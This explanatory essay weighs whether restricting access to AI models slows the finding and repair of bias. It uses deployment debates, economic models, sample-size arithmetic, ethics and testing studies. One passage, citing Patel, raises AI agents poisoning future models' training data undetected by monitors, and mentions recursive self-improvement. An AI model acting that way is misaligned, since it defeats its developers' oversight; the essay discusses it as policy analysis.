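# Does restricting access to AI systems slow the discovery and repair of bias and other faults?

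## The dispute over restricted access and usage data

Access to an AI model is restricted when its developer or a government chooses who may use it. Critics call this gatekeeping. Under the alternative, broad release, anyone can sign up to use the model, either free or for a fee. Some developers and commentators argue that a system's biases and failures are found only when many different people use it, so restricting access delays repairs. Others answer that developers can find many faults by testing before release, and that a company that releases a model before testing it makes the public bear the risks of testing.

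The disagreement became pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released its Mythos Preview model to only about 50 organisations. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* called it the first major language model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, to have its general release delayed for fear of disrupting society. The White House then blocked Anthropic from giving more organisations access, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #167*. By November, Mills (2026) had reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen unnamed sources described a debate over whether the leading laboratories should stop releasing their best models to the public.

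The first people to find faults in a new model are now often its developer's staff and a few dozen partner firms. Anthropic's partners in April were companies and organisations that build or maintain critical software. They are well placed to notice a security hole, but they might not notice if the model wrote worse job references for women.

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people that disadvantages some of them. Suppose managers all over a country ask a chatbot to turn their notes into job references, and from identical notes it writes "brilliant" and "a natural leader" for men but "diligent" and "pleasant" for women. Each letter looks fine on its own, so the manager who asked for Danielle's reference is content with it, and Danielle, who does not get the job, never sees Daniel's. An attentive reader can catch a factual error in a single letter,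 but somebody has to compare letters to find this bias.

A tester can check for bias in job references without any users by giving the system the same notes twice, changing only the name, and comparing the answers. Researchers call this a counterfactual test. However, the tester must first think of checking job references. Advocates of broad release expect real users to bring up tasks that no tester thought of, while advocates of restriction expect testers to think of most of the tasks that matter.

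### Who gets the model and who gets the records

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of ways to share a model, from full open-source sharing to models that only a select group of developers may know about. Four points on that range matter most for repairing faults. They differ in who receives usage data, which includes records of what real users ask and what the system answers, as well as ratings and complaints.

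| Form of release | Who gets access | Who receives usage data |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer, about its own staff only |
| Chosen partners | People and organisations that the developer or a government selects | The developer, as far as its contracts with the partners allow |
| Hosted access for all | Anyone who signs up | The developer, as far as its privacy terms allow |
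| Open weights | Anyone who can run a copy or find a company to run it | Whoever runs the copy, and normally not the developer |

With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can record conversations. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone may run the model. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, to more people or with more powerful versions, and checks what it has learned before each new step.

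Open weights give the widest access, but the developer receives almost no usage records. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, describe models on users' own hardware as "less monitorable or not monitorable". They are worried about malicious users, but the developer is equally unable to see when a model writes biased job references, and will learn of them only if somebody reports them or publishes a finding.

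Hardware costs limit who can run large open-weight models themselves. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that the graphics processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, even at reduced numerical precision and without counting servers. Most popular models are free for limited use when the developer or a hosting platform runs them. Ordinary people are therefore likely to use a large open-weight model through a hosting company. That company gets the usage records, though it may have had no part in training the model.

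Open weights let outsiders examine a model's internals, which a chat window does not. Seger and colleagues report the argument that this spreads auditing across a larger and more diverse group than any laboratory could employ. They point out that the argument assumes more people examining a model will find more flaws. A skilled outsider can also retrain her own copy to remove a fault, but the repair stays in that copy unless the developer adopts it. Wider access also does not always give more data to the people who can repair the model for everyone.

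Restrictions can also fail. Meta released the weights of its earlier LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. A week later, according to Seger and colleagues, someone leaked the weights, and they spread by public torrent. After such a leak, a developer faces the risks of wide access but gets hardly any information about how people use the model.

### The argument for learning from use

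OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a policy, which it calls iterative deployment, of releasing successive models and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Its fullest defence of the policy, *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, starts from a view about how AI progresses. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks) were to arrive in one sudden jump, developers could prepare only by practising for it, and would do well to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI says it used to think this way. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On that view, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

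OpenAI does not expect to predict every problem from theory, and it holds that developers must test systems in the real world as well as in experiments. Seger and colleagues give the same reason for wide access in more general terms, arguing that developers learn about uses and misuses in more contexts than they could have tested, or even imagined, on their own.

The argument for wider access is strong in the case of bias. Seger and colleagues mention the concern that developers at a few leading laboratories come from a narrow demographic, and that their products therefore perform unevenly for people of different ethnic, geographic, cultural, professional and financial backgrounds. If the developers are too alike to foresee how a model will treat people unlike themselves, they are also badly placed to write tests for bias. Giving those people access to the models is one remedy.

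OpenAI qualifies its support for iterative deployment. It assesses models before deployment as well as after, and it foresees models so risky that it would confine them to trusted users or constrained settings, or release only tools that those models had developed. It also concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This is a large concession because the argument for iterative deployment depends on lessons carrying over from one model to the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a similar concern. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases fit that description.

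The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since taken the argument further, in reply to Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would, among other things, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. One measure was a waiting period, 60 to 90 days at first, before a laboratory could use a newly trained model to develop a stronger one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, an essay of 2 December, accepts the wait but would also require that the public had been able to use a model for at least 90 days before it could help to build its successor.

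Much of Patel's case is that a company has the dangers backwards if it calls a model too dangerous for the public but lets it build the next generation of models. If the company's monitors cannot catch the model helping somebody make a bioweapon, he argues, nobody should rely on them to catch a group of AI agents poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. A spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

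Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen unless a rule prevents it. Releasing a model publicly takes time, because the laboratory has to build misuse filters and interfaces, secure cloud deployments and handle legal issues. Release may also provoke a political reaction if each new model threatens another set of jobs. The revenue from a few more months of sales seems small compared with the gains from reaching superintelligence first.

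He thinks that after training a model, companies should take the time to make it honest and helpful, and to build the classifiers and monitors that stop it from assisting with bioweapons or cyberattacks, before they release it. The 90 days would start only after this work was done. He also allows that the public version might refuse to do advanced machine-learning research.

Patel is too quick to treat the problems of public release as a subset of those that a laboratory must solve anyway before it lets one model build another. A public model has to withstand strangers who will try one prompt after another until a safeguard fails, while a company can vet its staff and limit what they do. A model could therefore be acceptable for internal use but not for public release. This objection is weaker where the danger comes from the model itself, which is Patel's main concern.

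His condition is also practical because outsiders could see whether a company had met it. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the promise because Anthropic itself decides what counts as that research and what counts as exempt safety work. A company would find it much harder to misrepresent a public release date than to misclassify its research.

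All this concerns alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, far more than bias. It applies to bias in one respect, because people who use a model for AI research bring it AI research problems. Patel remarks that self-improvement inside Anthropic does not require Claude to be good at animated videos or PowerPoint slides. It does not require Claude to write good job references either, and few people inside the company would have a chance to notice bad ones.

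### The argument that the public pays for the test

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that raises concerns about AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". He said gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities and behaviours before the developer has fully dealt with them.

A critic of early release can accept that developers learn a great deal from use and still object to who is harmed in the process. In the job reference example, the evidence of bias consists of letters that managers have already sent. By the time there are enough letters to show a pattern, some women have lost jobs because of them. Only their managers signed up for the chatbot, so the women never agreed to any terms of service, and nobody is likely to tell them afterwards what happened. The developer gains both the knowledge and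 the revenue. If a counterfactual test with invented names would have revealed the same pattern before release, the developer could have learned about it using some computing time, without anyone losing a job.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, also criticized the company's statement, saying it misdescribed OpenAI's own history. OpenAI had used GPT-2 as its example of the old, over-cautious approach, because in 2019 it initially withheld the full model for fear of malicious use. According to Nolan, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden jumps.

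thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, defends the same decision. People were demanding the full model at once, with open weights, when nobody knew what it would do in the wrong hands. The answer turned out to be nothing much, but on this account the purpose of iterative deployment is to find that out while the developer can still switch the model off.

The stepwise release is good evidence that Brundage is right. If he is, restricting access is compatible with learning from use, because developers who stage a release restrict access in order to learn. People still dispute how fast to expand access and what finding should stop the expansion. thezvi supports iterative deployment at present, subject to proper precautions, but only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop".

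Brundage's deeper worry was about the burden of proof. He read OpenAI's statement as setting a standard under which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies holding a model back. With bias, the choice of who bears that burden nearly decides whether a model is released. If most of the evidence comes from use, a developer who insists on overwhelming evidence before holding a model back will always release it. But if developers had to prove that a model has no bias, they could never release one, because no finite set of tests covers every task and every group of people. A workable rule would have to name the tests a model must pass at each step and the results that would halt the next one.

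Suspicion about motives makes agreement on such a rule harder. Some critics in 2019 took OpenAI's caution for a publicity stunt. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* raised similar doubts in 2026 about whether talk of danger is marketing, whether it hides a shortage of computing power, and who gains when a few already dominant companies hold the most capable models. These doubts are a reason to want outside checks, because a developer that alone decides who gets access also decides who can test its reasons for excluding others. They do not show that a stated danger is unreal.

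### Five links between access and repair

For wider access to end in a repaired fault, five things have to happen in turn:

1. People get access to the model.
2. They use it in varied ways.
3. Someone records the use.
4. Someone looks for the fault.
5. Someone repairs it.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold, and researchers can test them separately. A restriction directly limits access, but its effect on variety depends on whom the developer lets in. Fifty software companies will put a narrower set of requests to a model than fifty organisations that include schools, clinics and job centres, and a small, well-chosen group may well find more biases than a far larger group of programmers.

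Recording usage fails most clearly with open weights, but it can also fail on a developer's own servers. To find the pattern in the job references, an analyst needs to know which letters are about women, and first names show this. Most conversations contain no such clue, so a record of what someone asked may not show which group that person belongs to.

Someone then has to examine the usage data. Users will report crashes and absurd answers, but Danielle doesn't know she has anything to complain about. A developer could hold a billion conversations and learn nothing about job references if it never assigned anyone to compare them. Patel's rule, as he words it, counts days of public deployment, so a company could satisfy it without reading any logs. Public access does let journalists and academics run their own comparisons. An audit, a structured examination by people who did not build the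 system, also allows outside comparisons, but it requires access for only a few specialists.

The weakest step in finding and repairing faults limits what the other steps can achieve. If a developer looks for only one in ten of the biases that its records could reveal, having ten times as many users will produce more records, but the other nine biases will still go unexamined. Restricting access delays repair when the obstacle is that the users are too few or too similar. If nobody looks for faults, or nobody acts on the ones they find, opening the model to the public mostly increases the number of people affected.

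How a repair reaches users depends on how the model was released. When a developer corrects a hosted model, every user gets the corrected version as soon as it is on the developer's servers. People who run open weights on their own machines keep the version they downloaded until they choose to replace it. Solaiman and colleagues count that stability among the benefits of local hosting, but it also preserves any bias the model had when it was downloaded.

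## Theory: how much use reveals a fault, and when early release is worth its risk

Advocates of broad release are right that rare faults take a great deal of use to find. A short calculation shows how much.

Suppose a fault appears at random in a fraction p of conversations. The probability that n conversations are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. For the fault to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, this probability must fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations has about a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 of them.

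The rule also works in reverse. A tester who holds 3,000 conversations without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. But at 100 million conversations a day, a rate just below one in a thousand would still produce nearly 100,000 failures daily.

Suppose that once in a million conversations, a chatbot adds a false accusation of theft to something it writes about a real person. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million conversations to be fairly sure of seeing this happen. Reaching that number takes 15 weeks for a developer whose chosen partners hold 200,000 conversations a week, and about 43 minutes for one with 100 million conversations a day.

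Broad release therefore reveals the fault much sooner, but it harms about as many people before discovery as restricted release does. Both developers need the same 3 million conversations, in which the chatbot will make about three false accusations on average. If the repair then takes 30 days and the service stays open meanwhile, the broad release will produce another 3,000 false accusations on average, while the restricted one will produce fewer than one.

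Somebody also has to notice the fault when it occurs. If only one false accusation in a hundred leads to a complaint, the developers need 300 million conversations, which would take three days with the broad release and about 29 years with the restricted one. A developer with few users therefore can't wait for users to report faults that are both rare and seldom reported, and has to search for them. Red-teamers who try to provoke false accusations might succeed once in a hundred attempts, so 300 attempts would be enough. Researchers have also developed methods that forecast rare failures from much smaller tests. Both approaches work only for failures that somebody has thought of.

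The calculation also assumes that restricted users do the same things with the model as everyone else. If the fault appears only in job references and the partners never use the model to write them, they won't find it, however long they have access.

### Why bias needs a different calculation

To establish bias, an analyst has to estimate error rates for two groups accurately enough to tell them apart, so a single mistake is not enough. Suppose a chatbot makes a damaging mistake in 2% of the reference letters it writes for men and 3% of those it writes for women. With 100 letters for each group, the analyst would expect two mistakes for men and three for women, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

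The standard formula for the number of conversations needed from each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and it reflects two conventional choices. The analyst accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,820 conversations per group. Smaller gaps are much more expensive to find, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 per group.

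Men and women both supply plenty of conversations, but small minorities do not. If a group supplies 1% of the traffic, the developer needs about 382,000 conversations in all to collect 3,820 from that group. At 0.1% it needs 3.8 million. With the invented traffic figures above, the restricted developer would wait about two weeks in one case and 19 weeks in the other, and the developer with the broad release would wait less than an hour in both. (These totals are somewhat high. The majority supplies far more than 3,820 conversations, and because its rate is then known so precisely, about 2,280 from the minority would be enough if the minority has the 3% rate.)

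A developer can avoid most of this by recruiting testers from the group. It then needs 3,820 conversations from them and as many from other people, whatever share of ordinary traffic the group supplies. If that share is 0.1%, each conversation with a recruited tester replaces a thousand ordinary ones. So a developer that chooses the right testers can detect bias against a known group in a known task without an enormous user base. Advocates of broad release can still point to groups and tasks that the developer did not know to recruit for, but how well ordinary traffic covers those depends on who uses chatbots.

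The formula assumes that the analyst knows which group each conversation belongs to and which answers contain errors. Neither is obvious in recorded traffic. Suppose that a group supplies 1% of conversations and that an automatic labeller is right 99% of the time for both members and non-members. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will correctly label 990 as coming from the group and wrongly label another 990 from other people, so half of the supposed group will be outsiders. The group's apparent error rate falls from 3% to 2.5%, and the analyst now needs 13,800 labelled conversations. Recruited testers can state which group they belong to.

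Someone also has to judge the answers. Grading 3,820 conversations from each of two groups at five minutes per conversation takes about 640 hours, whether a company has 100 million conversations a day or 200,000 a week.

Repeated conversations with one user provide less information than the same number with different users, because each person tends to ask for similar things in similar words. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per user and r is the correlation between conversations by the same person. If 200 testers hold 20 conversations each and r is 0.1, their 4,000 conversations are equivalent to about 1,380 independent ones. The developer would need about 555 such testers instead. A restricted release with a few very active partners has the same problem.

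Counterfactual tests need even fewer letters and don't have to involve the public. The two letters in each pair come from notes that differ only in the name, so differences between requests cancel out. If putting a woman's name on the notes spoiled 1% of otherwise sound letters and never improved one, about 780 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

### Three economic models of early release

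These calculations show how much use it takes to find a fault, but not whether the knowledge is worth the harm done in getting it. Economists have studied that question with models of a society that does not yet know how dangerous a new technology is, and have made opposite recommendations.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for delay in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. People grow more confident each year that no disaster is coming if none has happened, but their confidence grows at the same rate however many sectors have switched, so early use doesn't help society learn about the risk. Early users gain some extra output but risk getting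 stuck with the new technology. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and bring in the rest as confidence grows.

In their numerical illustration, the chance that the technology is disastrous is 20% at the start, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a few years' delay matters less when the future gains are so large.

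The delays are that long because the disaster would take so long to appear. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's updating rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20% chance only to about 8%. Biased job references would appear in the first week of use, so the 40- and 60-year delays don't show how long a developer should hold back a chatbot to check for bias.

For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on use. They defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn about misuse, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

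Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a model on that possibility. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. In the first of the model's two periods, a regulator chooses what share of the possible uses of AI to allow. If AI is harmful, the regulator finds out with a probability equal to that share, so allowing no uses reveals nothing, allowing 5% gives a 5% chance of discovering the harm, and allowing all of them makes discovery certain.

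If the regulator can withdraw the AI afterwards, this kind of learning favours faster adoption. Even a regulator who expects somewhat more harm than benefit in the first period should allow full use, because the knowledge gained will be valuable enough in the second period to justify the expected loss. A more pessimistic regulator should allow no use. Partial release is never the best choice in this version of the model, so it is hard to cite in support of staged release.

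The result changes when adoption is irreversible, so that whatever share the regulator allows in the first period has to continue in the second. Partial release can then be best. Gans calls a regulator optimistic if she expects AI to do more good than harm on present knowledge, and pessimistic if she expects the opposite. He compares each case with one in which nobody can learn anything:

| How the regulator learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
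|---|---|---|
| Through use | Allow more at first | Optimists allow less, pessimists may allow more |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists allow less, pessimists do not change |

Gans thinks lab learning works where people and things behave in the lab as they do outside it, as with drugs and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. In his own commentary, Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans takes a milder position than in the reversible case of his model. He warns that AI's consequences will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

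*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also recommends small experiments when the possible harm is large and uncertain. In its model, a developer can first release an algorithm to a limited number of people, which the paper calls beta testing. The chance of learning about the algorithm's social costs rises steeply with the first testers and then flattens out, and it may reach certainty well before everyone has access. The paper quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The model supports his view that learning requires use, but it generally favours a much smaller first release than a company would choose for itself.

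Companies release algorithms too widely because other people suffer most of the harm. The textbook remedy is liability, which makes a developer take the damage its algorithm does into account by making it pay for all of it. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works when the developer and society agree about the risks and fails when the developer is more optimistic. A company that sincerely believes its model is harmless expects to pay little, so liability does not restrain it. Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. They therefore propose an approach that does not require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator would first decide whether to allow full release or only a test on a limited number of users, and later use the results to approve the algorithm or have it withdrawn.

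An earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) concluded instead that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The later version puts much more weight on disagreement about risk. The policy advice is evidently sensitive to the model's assumptions, so both versions are better read as showing which facts matter than as settled guidance.

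Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of the beta testing they had predicted. But the households in their model are all identical, so any group of testers of a given size is as good as any other, and no fault can harm only some people. The model therefore cannot be used to judge whether Anthropic's partners were suited to finding bias.

### What a small release teaches

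The three models differ mainly in how they assume knowledge depends on use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it does not depend on use at all. Gans assumes that it grows in proportion to use, so little is learned from a small release, whereas in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues a great deal can be. How reversible the release is also matters, but a disagreement about reversibility alone would not lead Gans to the opposite conclusion from Acemoglu and Lensman.

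The rule of three supports Guerreiro and colleagues where faults appear at random in individual conversations. Finding such faults depends on the number of conversations, not on the share of the public with access. If full release would bring 100 million conversations a day, 5% of that volume would be 5 million, enough to expose a one-in-a-million fault in less than 15 hours.

Gans's assumption fits harms that arise only when nearly everyone uses a system. If one employer's chatbot writes weaker reference letters for women, they can apply elsewhere with references from somebody else. But if every employer uses that chatbot, these women may lose out everywhere they apply. A small trial could show the difference in the letters, but it would not directly show this wider effect.

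Some evidence takes time as well as use to gather. Finding out whether blander references lead to fewer women being hired means waiting for hiring decisions that may take months, and writing a hundred times as many letters on the first day will not bring those decisions forward. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning through both use and waiting. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator caps the scale of the technology at each date and revises the cap as information arrives, while the company remains free to go more slowly. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company will learn or how far its interests differ from society's.

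The intuition is that the company gains more from success than society does, or bears less of the harm, so if even the company holds back, doing so is also better for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of all the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The speed limit closely resembles a staged release in which an outsider controls the stages. To set it correctly, the regulator still needs its own estimates of the benefits, the harms and how much each stage will reveal.

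### A two-period example

An example, again with invented numbers, shows how much it matters what a small release reveals. One unit of exposure is everyone using a model for one period, and it brings a benefit of 2. With probability 0.3, the model has a fault that causes harm of 10 per unit of exposure. Once the developer knows about the fault, it can be repaired without expense or effort.

If the developer releases the model to everyone, the expected result in the first period is 2 − (0.3 × 10) = −1. Assume that full release always reveals any fault, so everyone has a sound model in the second period, which is worth 2. The total is −1 + 2 = 1.

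Now suppose that the developer releases it to 5% of users. The first period is worth 5% of −1, or −0.05. With probability L, this limited use settles whether the fault exists, and everyone gets a sound model in the second period. Otherwise the developer leaves access at 5%, for another −0.05. The total is

−0.05 + 2L − 0.05(1 − L) = −0.10 + 2.05L

This exceeds 1 when L is above about 0.54, so restriction is the better choice if the small release has a slightly better than even chance of resolving the question.

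Under Gans's assumption, 5% of users would reveal a fault with probability 0.05, so broad release would clearly be better. Guerreiro and colleagues' formula raises the share of users to a power below 1. If only a release to everyone is certain to give an answer, a power below about 0.21 puts L above the threshold. In the same calculation, if pre-release tests without any users give an answer with probability L, and the developer otherwise withholds the model, the result is 2L, so tests beat full release when they succeed more than half the time.

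Larger or lasting harms change the result much more than small adjustments to L. If the harm from the fault is 30 instead of 10, full release is worth 2 − 9 = −7 in the first period and −5 in total, which is worse than never releasing the model. If the harm stays at 10 but cannot be undone, everyone exposed in the first period suffers it again in the second, even after the repair, and full release is worth −1 in each period.

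| Case | Full release | Release to 5% | 5% beats full release | 5% beats no release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 10, repairable | 1 | −0.10 + 2.05L | If L is above 0.54 | If L is above 0.05 |
| Harm 30, repairable | −5 | −0.70 + 2.35L | Always | If L is above 0.30 |
| Harm 10, lasting | −2 | −0.10 + 1.90L | Always | If L is above 0.05 |

Job references probably fall between the repairable case and the lasting one. The developer can correct the chatbot for everyone but cannot give Danielle the job she lost, and a worse first job may lower her pay for years.

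The example also favors full release by assuming that full use always reveals the fault. That is reasonable if the fault makes a chatbot crash, but finding bias requires somebody to compare the letters. If nobody does, and the model stays on the market unchanged, the second period repeats the first and full release is worth −2 even in the mildest case. If somebody finds the fault with probability F, the total is −1 + 2F − (1 − F), or −2 + 3F, which is positive only if F exceeds two thirds.

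L depends on who is in the 5%, so deciding what percentage of the public should have access is not enough to determine it. For bias in job references, L could be near zero if the 5% are all programmers, and close to 1 if the developer recruits people from different groups and asks them to write references.

### Who bears the risk

The benefits and harms of release fall on different people, which a single total doesn't show. Suppose the developer collects the whole benefit as revenue but bears only a tenth of the harm. If the fault does 30 units of harm, full release is worth −5 to society, but to the developer it is worth 2 − (0.3 × 3) = 1.1 in the first period and 2 in the second. A rational developer would therefore release the model to everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same tendency in their model, where companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they ignore part of the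 damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators could keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until more is known, while allowing it elsewhere. They note that the European Union's proposed AI Act counted employment among its high-risk uses. A chatbot might then be available for recipes and travel plans long before anyone could use it for job references. This restriction protects applicants, but it also prevents people from learning through use how the chatbot handles references, so it works well only if testers study that task in the meantime.

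The philosopher Ibo van de Poel would call the early release of such a chatbot a social experiment. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge. While a technology is new it is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do to society. By the time the effects are clear, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel thinks that trying harder to predict the effects will still leave surprises and can draw attention to dramatic but unlikely scenarios. He prefers to introduce a technology gradually, so that people can monitor its effects as they emerge and use what they learn to improve it. This is close to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, but he also requires such experiments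 to meet ethical conditions.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog post about van de Poel's article, contrasts the iPhone, which went straight on sale, with a revolutionary cancer drug, which would have needed a decade of trials. Patients in drug trials give informed consent, and some writers on engineering ethics have proposed requiring it for new technology too. Van de Poel gives several reasons why this doesn't work. A developer may be unable to identify everyone its technology will affect. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would let any one person veto the technology, however much others stood to gain. And when the risks are unknown, nobody can give informed consent.

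A group of representatives could consent on behalf of the people affected. Van de Poel replies that requiring them to be unanimous would again be too strict, and he doubts that a majority's agreement would still be informed consent. Danielle's case supports him, since only her manager agreed to use the chatbot.

van de Poel turns instead to four principles from medical ethics and derives conditions for social experiments from them. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, and beneficence means doing good. Respect for autonomy is the broader principle behind informed consent, and justice concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. For the job references, avoiding harm would mean running counterfactual tests before release. Respecting autonomy might mean that employers have to tell applicants when a chatbot wrote their reference and let them ask for another. Justice would count against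 a release in which managers save time and women bear the risk.

The people denied access can appeal to the same principles. In the example above, the model has no fault in seven cases out of ten. In those cases, the 95% of users who wait through the first period lose a combined benefit of 1.9 without avoiding any harm, and they did not consent to that loss either. The losses are also uneven. Gans cites studies in which AI improves productivity most among workers with relatively little skill or experience. A large firm with early access could hire good writers anyway, while an applicant who struggles with written English may have no other help with her letter. If the developer gives access only to large firms, restriction adds to the advantages they already have.

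This reply is strongest where the expected harm is small or the restriction drags on without anyone learning from it. It is weaker where outsiders bear the harm, because a person who wants a useful tool is then asking other people to accept a risk for her benefit. Developers can also reduce the conflict by giving early access to people from the groups that restriction would otherwise exclude. For example, they can pay consenting testers from those groups to write trial references that no employer will see, so that nobody loses a job because of a biased letter.

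## Experiments on what tests before release can find

Whether restricting access delays repair depends largely on how much a developer can learn before release. The most encouraging evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests face recognition algorithms submitted by developers on photographs the developers never see. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police files. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces.

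NIST could find all this without any member of the public using the algorithms. It has kept testing new submissions and publishing their error rates for different groups, so a developer can check whether a repair worked before selling the next version.

But face recognition is unusually easy to test. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and the US government already held millions of photographs with details of the people in them. A chatbot does thousands of different tasks, and most of its answers are not simply right or wrong.

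### Artificial tests and realistic tasks

Developers often test chatbots for bias with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) studied whether such benchmarks predict how models behave when people give them ordinary work. They took three artificial tests of whether a model links jobs with men or with women, and compared the results with those from three realistic writing tasks.

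For one artificial test, the researchers gave each model sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asked whom "he" referred to (the physician). They then changed "he" to "she" and measured how much the model's confidence fell. For the other two tests, they gave the model unfinished phrases such as "accountant is" and scored, in different ways, how likely it was to continue with a male or female word.

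The three realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a sketch of an imaginary user for product designers to work from, and a short paragraph for people learning English. The researchers collected 30 or 64 texts per task for each of 40 occupations, and counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

They scored the texts in three ways, which can give opposite results. Suppose a model makes every engineer in its stories a man and every nurse a woman. The neutrality score, which is the average distance from an even split between men and women, would be the worst possible. So would the stereotype score, which measures how closely the texts follow the majority sex in each job. But the skew score, which is the average lean towards men, would be perfect because the engineers and nurses cancel out. A developer who reported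 only the skew score could call this model unbiased.

Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The medium-sized Llama 2 was the least biased of the three on every artificial test. On realistic writing tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons (three scores on each of three tasks), while a size chosen at random would be the least biased in three on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

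The experiment included only nine comparisons among three related models. A benchmark that picked the best model half the time would still have about a 9% chance of being right no more than twice in nine independent attempts. These attempts weren't fully independent, because several scores come from the same texts. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can't rely on these benchmarks to choose a model, but it doesn't show that they contain no information.

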